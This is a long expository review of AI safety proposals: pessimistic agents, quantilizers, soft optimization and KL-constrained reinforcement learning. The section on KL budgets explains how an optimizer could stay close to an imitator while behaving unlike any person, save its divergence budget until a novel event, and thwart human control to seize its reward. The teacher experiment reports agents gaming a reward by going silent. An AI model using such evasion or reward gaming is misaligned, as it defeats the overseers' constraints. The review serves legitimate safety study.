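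This argument is better than the one from continuity because it identifies where the extra performance would come from. It works best for patterns that the agent can use one at a time. If a plan relies on ten independent patterns, each 99 percent certain, the probability that all ten hold is only about 90 percent. The agent therefore assigns nearly 10 percent of its belief to models in which at least one pattern fails. A 99 percent pessimistic agent can ignore only models that hold less than 1 percent of its belief in total, so its worst case will include a failure. Each pattern would have to be about 99.9 percent certain for the agent to rely on all ten. A very capable system would presumably gain most over people through plans that chain many discoveries together, so the forecast of a modest advantage seems about right for 99 percent pessimism.

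### How much pessimism safety needs

The safety theorem generally requires a β much closer to 1. Suppose that the doom model for some catastrophe has a prior probability of one in a million. To guarantee a 99 percent chance that the agent does not cause the catastrophe, (1 − β) divided by one millionth must be at most 0.01, so 1 − β can be at most one in 100 million. With β at 0.99, the formula gives a probability of at least 1 − 10,000, which is negative and therefore guarantees nothing. A 99 percent guarantee at that β would require the doom model to have a prior probability of 1.

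One in a million may also be too high. In theoretical work on agents like this one, the usual prior halves a model's weight for every extra binary digit in its program. Twenty extra digits, less than three letters of ordinary text, reduce the weight by a factor of about a million, and a program that recognizes a catastrophe will surely need more. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a long time at first. The agent would learn from this, and the true model's probability, w(μ), could become quite large before the agent took over. But this raises only one factor in the product. The other, the ratio c_E, stays fixed however long the mentor acts, because the doom model predicts everything the mentor does just as well as the true model.

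Extra pessimism limits an agent only slightly where evidence can accumulate. If a rival model gives each observation half the probability that the true model gives it, its weight relative to the true model falls by a factor of about a million after 20 observations. An agent with β at 1 − 10⁻⁸ could therefore still become confident about patterns it sees tested daily, but it can't become confident about an event that has never happened.

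That restriction applies to good events too. The first cure for a disease also has a doom model, in which the world runs normally until the cure and then gives no reward. If this model's probability is above 1 − β, the agent will not produce the cure until its mentor has produced one. Complicated achievements have less probable doom models, so the restriction may not block them, but it may not block complicated disasters either. The agent could still be superhuman at familiar work by doing it faster or with fewer errors, but it would be poorly suited to the unprecedented achievements that the ceiling argument is about.

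In his post, Cohen says he expects more pessimism to make the agent less likely to exceed human performance and to increase the number of observations it needs before it starts to act. At a β large enough for safety, he writes, the agent "might never learn to be particularly superhuman". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that avoiding drastic actions in new situations would in some sense be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. But he doubted that a method with no information about what people value could rule out every catastrophe and remain useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

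The theorem gives a sufficient level of pessimism, but a lower level may be enough against particular dangers. In the keyboard example, β only has to be high enough to keep the benign hypothesis in the top set, and Cohen thinks this takes much less pessimism than the theorem requires. His forum post *safety cases for pessimism* adds that the agent needs less pessimism when the harmful model is more complex. So there may be a middle range of β in which the agent avoids the most likely disasters and still beats its mentor. Nobody has proved that this range exists, and designers who relied on it would give up the theorem's main attraction, which is that it covers dangers nobody has thought of.

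### Unlimited time, computing power and models

All the performance results concern what happens eventually, with no limit on how long it takes. They also compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent that has already ruined its prospects passes this comparison, because the mentor could do no better from there. In Cohen and Hutter's design, only the separate safety theorem guards against the agent ruining its prospects.

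Later work has tightened both points. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor from the same place and measure regret, the total reward by which the agent falls short. They prove that average regret per step and the rate of requests for help both shrink to zero, even when some errors are irreversible. Progress can be slow, because if n numbers describe each situation, their bound on total regret grows as the number of steps to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the average regret then takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives a faster rate for a pessimistic agent much like Cohen and Hutter's. Its total regret grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of steps, so cutting the average tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many steps. This regret is measured against an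 adaptive choice of the best among several mentors. If the mentors are good at different things, an agent that matches this choice could outperform each of them.

Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 work, as described by Plaut and colleagues, gives a stronger result on beating the mentor. Her agent reaches the best possible long-run reward even with a mediocre mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance, however small, of taking the best one. This proves that caution need not keep an agent near its mentor's level, but the proof assumes a finite number of situations and a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true.

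Cohen and Hutter must also assume that the truth is among the agent's world-models. This assumption is harmless if the collection of models contains every computable world, but then nobody can carry out the calculation. Their published algorithm examines every possible history up to some number of steps ahead. The coin-flip case has only two actions and three conceivable rewards, but with a discount factor of 0.9, the algorithm must look 44 steps ahead to reach an accuracy of 0.01. That means examining about 10³⁴ histories. A smaller collection is easier to search but more likely to leave out the truth. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) addresses this problem with hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified, and the agent again assumes the worst about that part.

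Some such assumption is needed for the mentor to withdraw. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that without restrictions on the problem, any agent whose rate of requests for help falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even though a safe policy exists. The agent must have some reason to think that new situations resemble old ones. Plaut and colleagues assume a measure of similarity between situations, while Cohen and Hutter rely on the prior.

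Cohen suggests a practical version in which an adversary takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but predicts the plan will go badly. The adversary could be a neural network. But he warns that the safety results may not hold for such approximations, and the theorems would not apply if the network failed to find the relevant model.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

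Some experimental evidence suggests that a system trained on human behaviour can do better than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The models predicted the next character of the record, without being given a board, the rules or any reward. Each model was trained only on games between players rated below a certain level, and the researchers estimated its rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

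The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The first model's lead over the best players it trained on is large enough to win more than 90 percent of the points against them. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players.

The gain came from lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as the players it was trained on did, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such an average of players can't beat the best of them. Near zero, it always plays the most likely move. If 40 percent of players find the best move in some position and the rest are spread evenly over six different blunders, the best move is the most common one and the model plays it every time. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 raised the estimated chance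 of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions.

Voting helps only when players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players vary less in the moves they choose in common positions, which they think explains the third model's failure. They also caution that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. In a position like the one before move 37, a low temperature makes the model play worse, because it would never choose a move that people play so rarely.

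Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model can outperform its teachers. They trained language models on texts by simulated experts who each knew part of a large network of facts about fictional people and places. When 100 experts were each right about only 20 percent of the facts but made unrelated errors, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. With enough specialists who each knew as little as 1 percent of the facts and wrote mostly about what they knew, the model came close to perfect accuracy.

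Questions were harder when they combined facts from two specialists, so that no single expert could answer them. The model got 34 percent of these right, compared with 20 percent for simple guessing rules. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60 percent right. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", so it does not cover abilities that none of the teachers has even in part.

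None of these models was pessimistic, so the experiments don't test Cohen and Hutter's agent. They do weaken one argument for it by showing that imitation alone can outperform the people imitated. They also suggest using a low-temperature imitator as the mentor. Cohen and Hutter allow any trusted policy in that role, and an imitator that had proved safe would raise the minimum performance that their theorem guarantees. But an imitator doesn't learn from reward. A low-temperature copy of the coin-flipping mentor would gain nothing, because heads and tails are equally common, while the pessimistic agent can learn that heads gives more reward.

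## The view that searching less hard is enough: quantilizers and mild optimization

Cohen and Hutter's agent judges plans pessimistically, but it still looks for the best plan it can find. Other proposals limit how hard the system searches. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a page by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a system asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without spending further effort on tiny improvements in its score.

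Pessimism lowers the scores of uncertain plans and then picks the plan with the highest score, while mild optimization leaves the scores alone and limits how hard the system selects for high ones. This difference matters when the measure of uncertainty is flawed, because a pessimistic system that searches billions of plans will tend to find those whose uncertainty it underestimates, such as plans on which five reward models make the same mistake. Arbital similarly argues that a system trying as hard as possible to minimize its measured side effects is likely to break a measure with even a subtle flaw. A mild enough search may never reach the plans that a flawed measure gets wrong.

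### Why a target score is not enough

The simplest way to search less hard is to stop at a score that is good enough, which economists call satisficing. Suppose the system's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. More pink cars add nothing, but a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success has higher expected utility than one with a 0.999 chance, so a maximizer would keep using resources to raise the probability.

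A threshold removes that pressure. The system could accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. But turning all reachable matter into pink cars also passes the threshold, and so does building a second AI that maximizes. As Arbital explains, a satisficer may accept a plan to build a maximizer as readily as a plan to build another satisficer.

A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, so its choice depends on how common an action is as well as how well it scores. If people given some task would build a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 would do so at most one time in 100,000. MIRI presents this as an advantage over satisficing, but the advantage depends on what the base policy does. People now routinely hand tasks to AI agents, so a policy that imitates them would delegate often, and the quantilizer could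 delegate up to ten times as often.

### The bound and its proof

Write D(a) for the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Let c(a) be any cost that the proxy reward leaves out, with c(a) never below zero. Since Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every action,

expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (base policy's expected cost) / q

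A quantilizer limits expected harm even if nobody knows what that harm is. Taylor gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If one in a million of a human trader's decisions would cause a crash, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would cause one with at most one in 10,000 of its decisions.

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better under this kind of limit. Suppose an adversary can attach hidden costs to any actions, as long as the base policy's expected cost stays at k. An action that the base policy takes one time in 1,000 can then cost 1,000k, and a system that takes it half the time has an expected cost of 500k. In general, the worst-case expected cost is k times the largest factor by which the system raises the probability of any action. If designers cap that factor at 1/q, a system earns the most proxy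 reward by raising the probabilities of the best-ranked actions to the cap and dropping the rest, as a quantilizer does. An ordinary optimizer may choose an action that the base policy never takes, in which case its worst-case cost has no limit.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee requires the proxy reward to err mainly by overrating actions. Suppose doctors prescribe two drugs equally often. One has a hidden harm of 1,000 and the other a hidden benefit of 1,000, so the hidden effects average zero. If the proxy reward slightly favours the harmful drug, a quantilizer with q at 1/2 always prescribes it and loses 1,000. The bound on expected harm still holds if the benefit is ignored, since the average harm only doubles from 500 to 1,000. But a designer who looked only at the average hidden effect would expect no loss. Carey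 proves that when hidden harms and hidden benefits are both unlimited, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

Random selection helps most when the proxy has a few extreme errors. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent in a world where the observed reward is wrong in some states. The agent visits every state, then settles in one picked at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. Suppose there are 10,000 states, and 100 of them are corrupted, with a true reward of 0 but an observed reward of 1. The other states have accurate observed rewards, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The paper's formula then sets δ at 0.9. About 990 accurate states and all 100 corrupted ones meet this threshold, so the agent settles in a corrupted state 9 percent of the time and earns about 0.86 on average. An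 agent that chose the highest observed reward would almost certainly settle in a corrupted state and earn nothing.

A quantilizer can still be unsafe if its base distribution is badly chosen. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends a theorem about power-seeking to quantilizers whose base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. Roughly, for most utility functions, such a quantilizer is at least as likely to choose from a larger set of outcomes as from a smaller set of the same kind. This favours actions that keep many outcomes within reach, as gaining power usually does. The factor of 1/q still limits the risk relative to random outcomes, but that offers little protection if random outcomes are themselves dangerous.

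### What a harder search buys

Suppose that the proxy rewards of the base policy's attempts are normally distributed, measured in standard deviations above the average attempt. The true reward that the quantilizer guarantees is its average proxy reward minus the largest possible hidden cost. The last two columns assume that the base policy's expected hidden cost is 0.01 or 0.0001 on the same scale.

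| q | Average proxy reward | Limit on cost, relative to base policy | Guaranteed true reward, hidden cost 0.01 | Guaranteed true reward, hidden cost 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.75 | 10 times | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| 1/100 | 2.67 | 100 times | 1.67 | 2.66 |
| 1/1,000 | 3.37 | 1,000 times | −6.6 | 3.27 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 4.95 | 1,000,000 times | −9,995 | −95 |

Reducing q from one in 1,000 to one in a million raises the average from about 3.4 standard deviations to about 5, but makes the bound on hidden cost 1,000 times looser. If the base policy's hidden cost is 0.01, the best guarantee is about 1.9 standard deviations, at a q of roughly 1/38. If the hidden cost is 0.0001, the best guarantee is about 3.4, at a q of roughly 1/2,600. So a base policy that is 100 times safer justifies a search about 70 times as hard, which raises the guarantee by about 1.4 standard deviations.

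Loosening the bound would improve quality more if quality had a heavier tail than the normal distribution. If the average quality of the top fraction q grew as the square root of 1/q, loosening the bound by a factor of 1,000 would multiply that average by about 32. Research ideas may be closer to this case than to the normal one, since a few are worth far more than the rest.

If the base policy imitates experts, an average 3.4 standard deviations above the typical attempt would beat almost all of them. But a quantilizer may still be very unlikely to produce work that people would practically never produce. If the base policy would make some discovery once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with q at one in a million has at most a one in a million chance of making it. Arbital raises the same worry about the long run, that if a very good future is improbable given the status quo, a quantilizer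 would apparently aim for something less good.

### Forty choices in a row

Most useful work requires many decisions, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The bound for a single choice compounds with each further choice. A quantilizer with q = 1/10 can make each action ten times as likely, so over forty choices it can make a particular sequence 10⁴⁰ times as likely.

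A simple case reaches this limit. Suppose that a disaster requires forty specific moves in a row and that people make each of them a tenth of the time. The whole sequence would occur by chance once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. But if each move has the highest proxy reward at its step, it alone makes up the top tenth from which the quantilizer samples, so the quantilizer makes all forty with certainty.

The multiplication matters little when each step does its own separate harm and no step affects the danger of another. The harms from the forty steps then add up, and since each is at most ten times its usual size, the total is at most ten times the usual total. Disasters that build up gradually, such as a slow accumulation of money or computer access, don't meet this condition.

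Designers could also quantilize once over whole plans of forty steps. The factor would then be 10 for the entire plan, but the system would do only about as well as the best tenth of complete human attempts. Making every step of a plan excellent would require a far smaller q, which would make the bound correspondingly looser.

### Whether danger rises as fast as power

The forum reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, but in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn suggests an easy way to build one. Developers would prompt a language model to describe how a good person would accomplish the task, sample 1/q answers and return the best. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 1/q, and the same limit applies because taking n samples makes any answer at most n times as likely to appear.

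Jermyn doubts that quantilizing would help much. A single sample gives the work of a random good person. It is very unlikely to contain a plan for taking over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, since both are rare in the base distribution. Drawing more samples makes both more likely. The model might then write as an extremely capable biologist having the best insight of their life, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist. He concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

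This is correct as a claim about the guarantee, because q sets both how strongly the quantilizer selects and how loose the bound is. The actual danger also depends on where the harmful answers rank. Suppose that one answer in a million is harmful and q is 1/1,000. The quantilizer's rate of harmful answers stays at one in a million if they score no better than others, but rises to one in 1,000 if they all rank in the top thousandth. Jermyn's deceptive AI is an example of the second case, since an impostor able to pass for a brilliant scientist would score very well.

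One commenter replied that quantilizers need to be safer than systems built without a generative model, in cases where the training data are safe and mild filtering is enough for the task. They do not also have to be safer than the generative models they sample from. The commenter expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than the possibility that the training data were unsafe.

Another reply proposed raising the base policy gradually. Developers would ask the model for the work of a fairly good biologist and feed the results back into it, so that its standard for fairly good research would gradually rise. Jermyn granted that a continuous path might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI, but he was not much reassured, because the path could still end at a dangerous model. Arithmetic supports his concern, because if each round trains the model on the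 top tenth of its previous outputs, ten rounds amount to one quantilizer with q at one in ten billion, measured against the original human data.

Taylor had proposed avoiding the trade-off through what she called targeted impact, in which designers specify a restricted domain where the quantilizer must have little impact and leave it freer elsewhere. Jermyn wrote that he did not see why this would help, since it seemed to produce the same algorithm.

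He is also sceptical that anyone can find a useful bound on the hidden harm. The problem is worst for rare disasters. If a million recorded human decisions include no disasters, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the disaster rate is below about three in a million. With q at 1/1,000, the quantilizer's disaster rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, and with q at one in a million, the records provide no guarantee.

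### Setting q by how well the reward generalizes

The table above suggests choosing q by estimating how wrong the proxy reward is on ordinary outputs, then searching only as hard as that error permits. Jeremy Gillen (2023) develops this idea in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, starting from a generalization bound, a limit on a learned function's average error on new examples of the kind it trained on. Developers can get one by withholding some human ratings from training and testing the reward model on them.

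In Gillen's version, the system has a probability distribution over possible utility functions, and the bound limits how badly that distribution can misjudge the true utility function on average over the base policy's behaviour. The system considers every utility function consistent with the bound and picks the policy with the best worst case. In his toy example with 40 policies, q falls from 0.63 to 0.36, 0.1 and finally 0.02 as the reward information improves. He acknowledges that Taylor had already proved a similar result for a simpler bound on the proxy's average error, under which the best policy is always a quantilizer.

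Under Gillen's bound, the best policy is sometimes a quantilizer that excludes the highest-scoring plans, because their estimates are too noisy to trust. In the running example, such a policy could drop plan C and keep plan B, much as a penalty on uncertainty would. His proposal therefore combines mild optimization with pessimism.

A commenter pointed out that a KL penalty also solves a worst-case problem of this type, with different assumptions about how the reward might be wrong. On this account, most methods already limit how hard they search, and the important question is which limit fits the errors that real reward models make. Gillen agreed, and thought his main contribution was to show that this worst-case problem is the one designers want to solve.

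His method also handles a long sequence of actions better than quantilizing each action separately. The system samples a plan one piece at a time, conditioning each choice on the earlier ones, so that the finished plan follows the distribution he derived for whole plans. This resembles quantilizing each action if the actions affect the cost independently, but if they interact, it resembles quantilizing the combination, and the factor of 10⁴⁰ does not arise.

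Error bounds can be much too loose. Gillen cites one that puts the error of a program for reading handwritten digits at no more than about 16 percent, when its estimated error is 1.8 percent. A system that relied on such a bound would search less hard than it safely could. Better statistics could fix that, but Gillen sees a deeper limit in the fact that people can rate only outcomes they can evaluate. A generalization bound gives little information about situations that never occur in the training data. He expects his method to "strongly limit capabilities until really good value learning techniques are developed", and he thinks this would tempt people to bypass it. This kind of mild optimization has no fixed limit on its capabilities, but they can grow only as fast as the reward improves.

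### Short steps that the user judges

Vanessa Kosoy, whose 2019 agent can outperform a mediocre mentor, has a proposal that is meant to keep repeated quantilizing safe. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains it plainly. Kosoy starts from what she calls the Hippocratic principle, that an AI should not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had worked alone.

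The user and the AI share a single channel, such as a keyboard, and at each step the AI either acts or lets the user act. The user regularly reports how likely she is to succeed or fail within the next hour, day or month if she gets no more help. By watching her, the AI learns what she tends to do and which actions she is later glad she took. It then plans over short periods. For the next hour, it might draw five samples from its model of what she would do and choose the one it expects to leave her most optimistic about success.

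Suppose she correctly estimates a 1 percent chance of irreversible failure in the next hour. Choosing among five samples can raise that chance to at most 5 percent. The AI takes over only if it can show that the benefits outweigh the added risk. If her chance of eventual success is 50 percent, 4 extra points of irreversible failure lower it by about 2 points, so the benefit of the AI's choice has to be larger than that. This comparison determines how strongly the AI selects, so nobody has to set q by hand.

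The risk still builds up each hour. At the 5 percent limit, the chance of an irreversible failure over eight hours is 34 percent, compared with 8 percent for the user alone. Kosoy's condition allows this only when the expected gains are large enough to compensate. The proposal therefore protects the user's overall prospects but can let the risk of disaster rise well above its original level.

Kosoy uses chess to explain how such a system could become superhuman. In each cycle, the AI finds a short line of play leading to a position that the user rates as good but would have needed luck to reach. If a player finds a certain strong continuation one time in five, five samples will include it 67 percent of the time. Over a whole game, these improvements add up to play substantially better than the user's. Kosoy accepts that the AI would play worse than an engine optimized only for winning, and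 that her system might not be competitive with an unconstrained one, but she thinks it might be good enough.

### Moves that people approve for the wrong reasons

A commenter on the proposal asked whether a system can reach superhuman performance by passing only through situations that people recognize as good. Chess programs beat people partly by playing moves that many people consider bad, and commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a bad move in Go. The commenter granted that a program could probably beat every member of a group of people while playing only moves that the group approves of.

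The commenter was more worried that people might approve of a good move for the wrong reasons. The user would then regularly be surprised by moves that turned out well in ways she had not foreseen. If such misjudgments were rare, quantilizing would mostly select moves that she understood. But the commenter argued that computers are so much better than people at chess that people probably misjudge a large share of the moves that both rank highly.

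Happy surprises are harmless in chess because the user and the engine share the goal of winning. To show what could happen when goals differ, the critic imagined a powerful AI that puts an enormous value on turning off the stars until the universe is colder. People find this frightening and forbid frightening actions, so the AI looks for a way to do it that does not frighten them. Quantilizing would stop the AI from exploiting tiny quirks of the world or behaving in very unfamiliar ways, but an AI that thoroughly outsmarts people could still choose ordinary-looking actions that lead to its goal.

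Kosoy answered the worry about misjudged moves by proposing to model the user as good at both searching and evaluating, but without some information that the AI can get, such as the results of a huge computation. For example, a player who knows that a move came from an exhaustive search of the game knows that it is good, even if she can't follow the reasons. On the stars, Kosoy replied that if the probability that the user would decide to turn them off is far below the quantilizing fraction, the AI is unlikely to do it either.

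The critic objected that an AI could turn off the stars through many steps that each look normal, rather than through a single action with its own small probability. This is the same problem as in the forty-move disaster, and the critic offered it as an explanation of why the bound becomes so much worse when a system quantilizes repeatedly.

Kosoy replied that in each short stretch of time, her system tries only to raise the user's evaluation at the end of that stretch, and then starts afresh. It has no long-term goal that it approaches in small, permissible steps. The critic admitted misreading the proposal and agreed that the story about the stars fails if the AI is only trying to raise the value that the user reports. The critic added that this relies heavily on those reports, and still did not want an AI to use Kosoy's model of the user to work out what people value.

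The remark about the reports is the more serious one, because choosing among five samples amplifies bad habits as readily as good ones. Suppose a researcher skips a tedious check one time in five, and skipping it makes her feel closer to success. There is a 67 percent chance that at least one of five samples skips the check, the same figure as for the strong chess continuation, and the AI will choose that sample if nothing else raises her optimism more. Because the samples imitate her own behaviour, they are still very unlikely to contain elaborate manipulation that she would never stumble on herself. They may well contain ordinary wishful thinking, though, which matters because the Hippocratic guarantee assumes that her estimates of irreversible failure are accurate.

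The proposal also needs an AI that accurately predicts the user's behaviour and later judgments. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* accepts that with accurate predictions the system could be superhuman and still no more dangerous than the user working alone. It objects that a predictor this capable may be a planner with its own goals, and that nobody could prove its predictions accurate without first solving that problem. Kosoy compares her approach to cryptography, where a proof covers every possible attack as long as its assumptions hold. She agrees that reaching such a proof for advanced AI would take a great deal of work.

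## The view that the safety guarantee weakens before capability runs out

The base policy for a KL penalty or a quantilizer is usually a model that imitates people, not the people themselves. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that a strong optimizer could exploit the difference by staying close to the imitator on the formal measure while behaving in ways no person would. The ceiling argument is that a cautious system will be safe but not capable enough, whereas on this view the system has more than enough capability, and designers have to limit it because the constraint no longer protects them.

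The argument assumes a fixed limit on KL divergence from the base policy, measured in nats. With a limit of b nats, a system can do with certainty something that the base policy would do with probability e^−b. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows behaviour that has about one chance in 22,000 under the base policy, and a limit of 20 nats allows behaviour that has about one chance in 485 million.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

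Suppose a trusted person always calls tails. An imitator trained on some of her calls gives heads a 1 percent chance, because those calls don't prove that she never calls heads. Her divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks excellent. If an optimizer then copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes calls heads and she never does. Cohen and colleagues use a similar coin example to prove that two policies can both be arbitrarily close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other.

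The problem arises because training penalizes an imitator heavily for failing to expect what the person did, but hardly at all for leaving a little probability on things she would never do. An optimizer rewarded for calling heads can exploit that leftover probability. Calling heads every time would make it diverge from the imitator by 4.6 nats, well within a limit of 10.

A different measure of distance would not necessarily help. Total variation distance treats raising an action's probability from 0 to 1 percent the same as raising it from 50 to 51 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward, even if the imitation is perfect. KL divergence keeps an action impossible if the base policy gives it no probability, but a careful imitator gives almost every action some probability.

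### What an honest imitator cannot rule out

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and, as in the prior discussed earlier, halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra binary digit in its program. Let E be an event that has never happened before. Once E occurs, there is a policy that earns more than any chosen value v below the best achievable one, and whose divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life, in bits, is less than

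d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ)

One bit is 0.69 nats, and K stands for the length of the shortest program that computes something.

- **d** is a constant that covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements.
- **K(U)** is the length of the program for the system's goal. A program that adds up rewards is very short.
- **K(E)** is the length of the program that recognizes the new event.
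- **K(v × ξ)** is the length of the program for v multiplied by ξ, the probability that the imitator's model gave to everything that has happened so far. The search needs this number to know when it has found a good enough policy.

The last term is the hardest to interpret, but v is adjustable. If designers of the bad policy accept at least half the best achievable value, they can always choose v to make the product a power of one half. The program then only has to store the exponent, which takes about 20 binary digits for a record containing a million bits of information. With seven more digits, they can get within 1 percent of the best value.

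Neither the person's character nor the amount of training data appears in the formula. This is because any hypothesis about the person has a twin that agrees with it until E happens and then predicts that she will pursue the system's goal almost perfectly. The twin is built like the doom models in Cohen and Hutter's 2020 proof, and its program is longer than the original's by the sum of the four terms. If that sum is 100 bits, the twin starts with at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight and keeps that share until E happens. The doom models made the 2020 agent avoid new events, but these twins make the imitator assign a small probability to bizarre behaviour, which is enough for the optimizer.

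A hundred bits is 69 nats, or about 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions, which would look negligible to anyone monitoring the average. The system could also save its whole budget for after E occurs by imitating faithfully until then.

The theorem is only about high reward, and a system whose best policy was harmless would also satisfy it. Cohen and colleagues state the further assumptions needed to conclude that disaster follows: that the system could maximize its reward by thwarting human control and setting the reward itself, that only unsafe strategies like this keep reward near its maximum permanently, and that the system is clever enough to recognize them. The theorem also does not show that a budget below the sum is safe, since a policy can do damage without coming near the maximum reward.

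How long a system runs also matters. Choosing the best of a billion samples uses about 20 nats, which is a lot of selection for a single answer but almost none when spread over a million decisions. A system that starts afresh on each short task might therefore do superhuman work on a budget too small to allow the policy the theorem describes. The theorem is most troubling for agents that pursue one goal for a long time.

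### Why more data helps so slowly

More data may not justify a much looser budget for an imitator. As data accumulates, more of the simple events have already happened and are no longer new. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The proof uses the time step to define an event that has never happened before. A program can recognize "It is now step 2⁴⁰", for example, by storing little more than the number 40. After a billion steps of data, the next power of two is 2³⁰, and after a trillion it is 2⁴⁰. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the stored number from 30 to 40, which takes six binary digits instead of five. The term K(v × ξ) may also grow by around ten binary digits, so the safe budget might rise by only about 8 nats in all.

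The worry that people will change character at step 2⁴⁰ seems odd, and a neural network may give that possibility more or less weight than an ideal reasoner would. Cohen and colleagues draw a practical parallel with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The comparison supports the claim that new situations keep arriving, but it doesn't show that an imitator assigns its leftover probability in those situations to goal-directed behaviour, which is what makes the theorem alarming.

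### A teacher who stops talking

To test whether real language models behave at all like this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the agent's base policy. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent collected these scores until the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

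The usual fixed penalty per token did not work. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that it outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the agent learned nothing. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for the conversation. They ran four experiments with the smaller budget and three with the larger, and discarded one 10-nat agent that earned much less reward than the others.

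The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing, which usually led the student to say nothing too. The scoring model rated an empty reply a neutral 0.5, and because empty turns are short, many fit into one conversation. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Both agents used most of their budget in the first few turns. Staying silent after that used little more, since Mixtral assigns a high probability to further empty turns once the transcript is full of them. The 10-nat agent had only moderate success and could not force the student to stay quiet.

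OpenAI's GPT-3.5, serving as judge, rated the untrained Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat agent in 85 percent of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent in 89 percent. It rated the 10-nat agent above the 20-nat one in 82 percent. When the researchers doubled the conversation's length without raising the budget, the average divergence per token halved, but empty turns remained as frequent for the 10-nat agent and became more frequent for the 20-nat one. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a system is behaving normally.

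Ten nats correspond to one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from the model of that data, as in the coin example. A reader of their paper on the forum LessWrong likened the result to adversarial examples, in which small changes to an image make a classifier misread it.

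The experiment leaves the most worrying part of the theory untested. The theorem relies on near-optimal behaviour being simple because it is the best way to earn reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The agent was also a weak optimizer, with a single trained layer on top of Mixtral's internal signals, and the harm was a teacher's rudeness. Cohen and colleagues wrote that systems of the time were "too weak to exhibit this theorized failure precisely", and kept that statement in the peer-reviewed version of 2025. They did observe that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple habit that its human examples probably lack, and that a fairly tight budget doesn't prevent it.

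### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It keeps a set of the most probable hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses about the person who calls tails. One is that she never calls heads, and the other is that she calls heads 2 percent of the time. An ordinary imitator averages these and gives heads a 1 percent probability. The pessimistic imitator gives heads zero and tails 98 percent, and it asks her what to do the remaining 2 percent of the time.

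If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a given budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person, a guarantee that ordinary imitation doesn't provide. In the example, no finite budget lets an optimizer call heads. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

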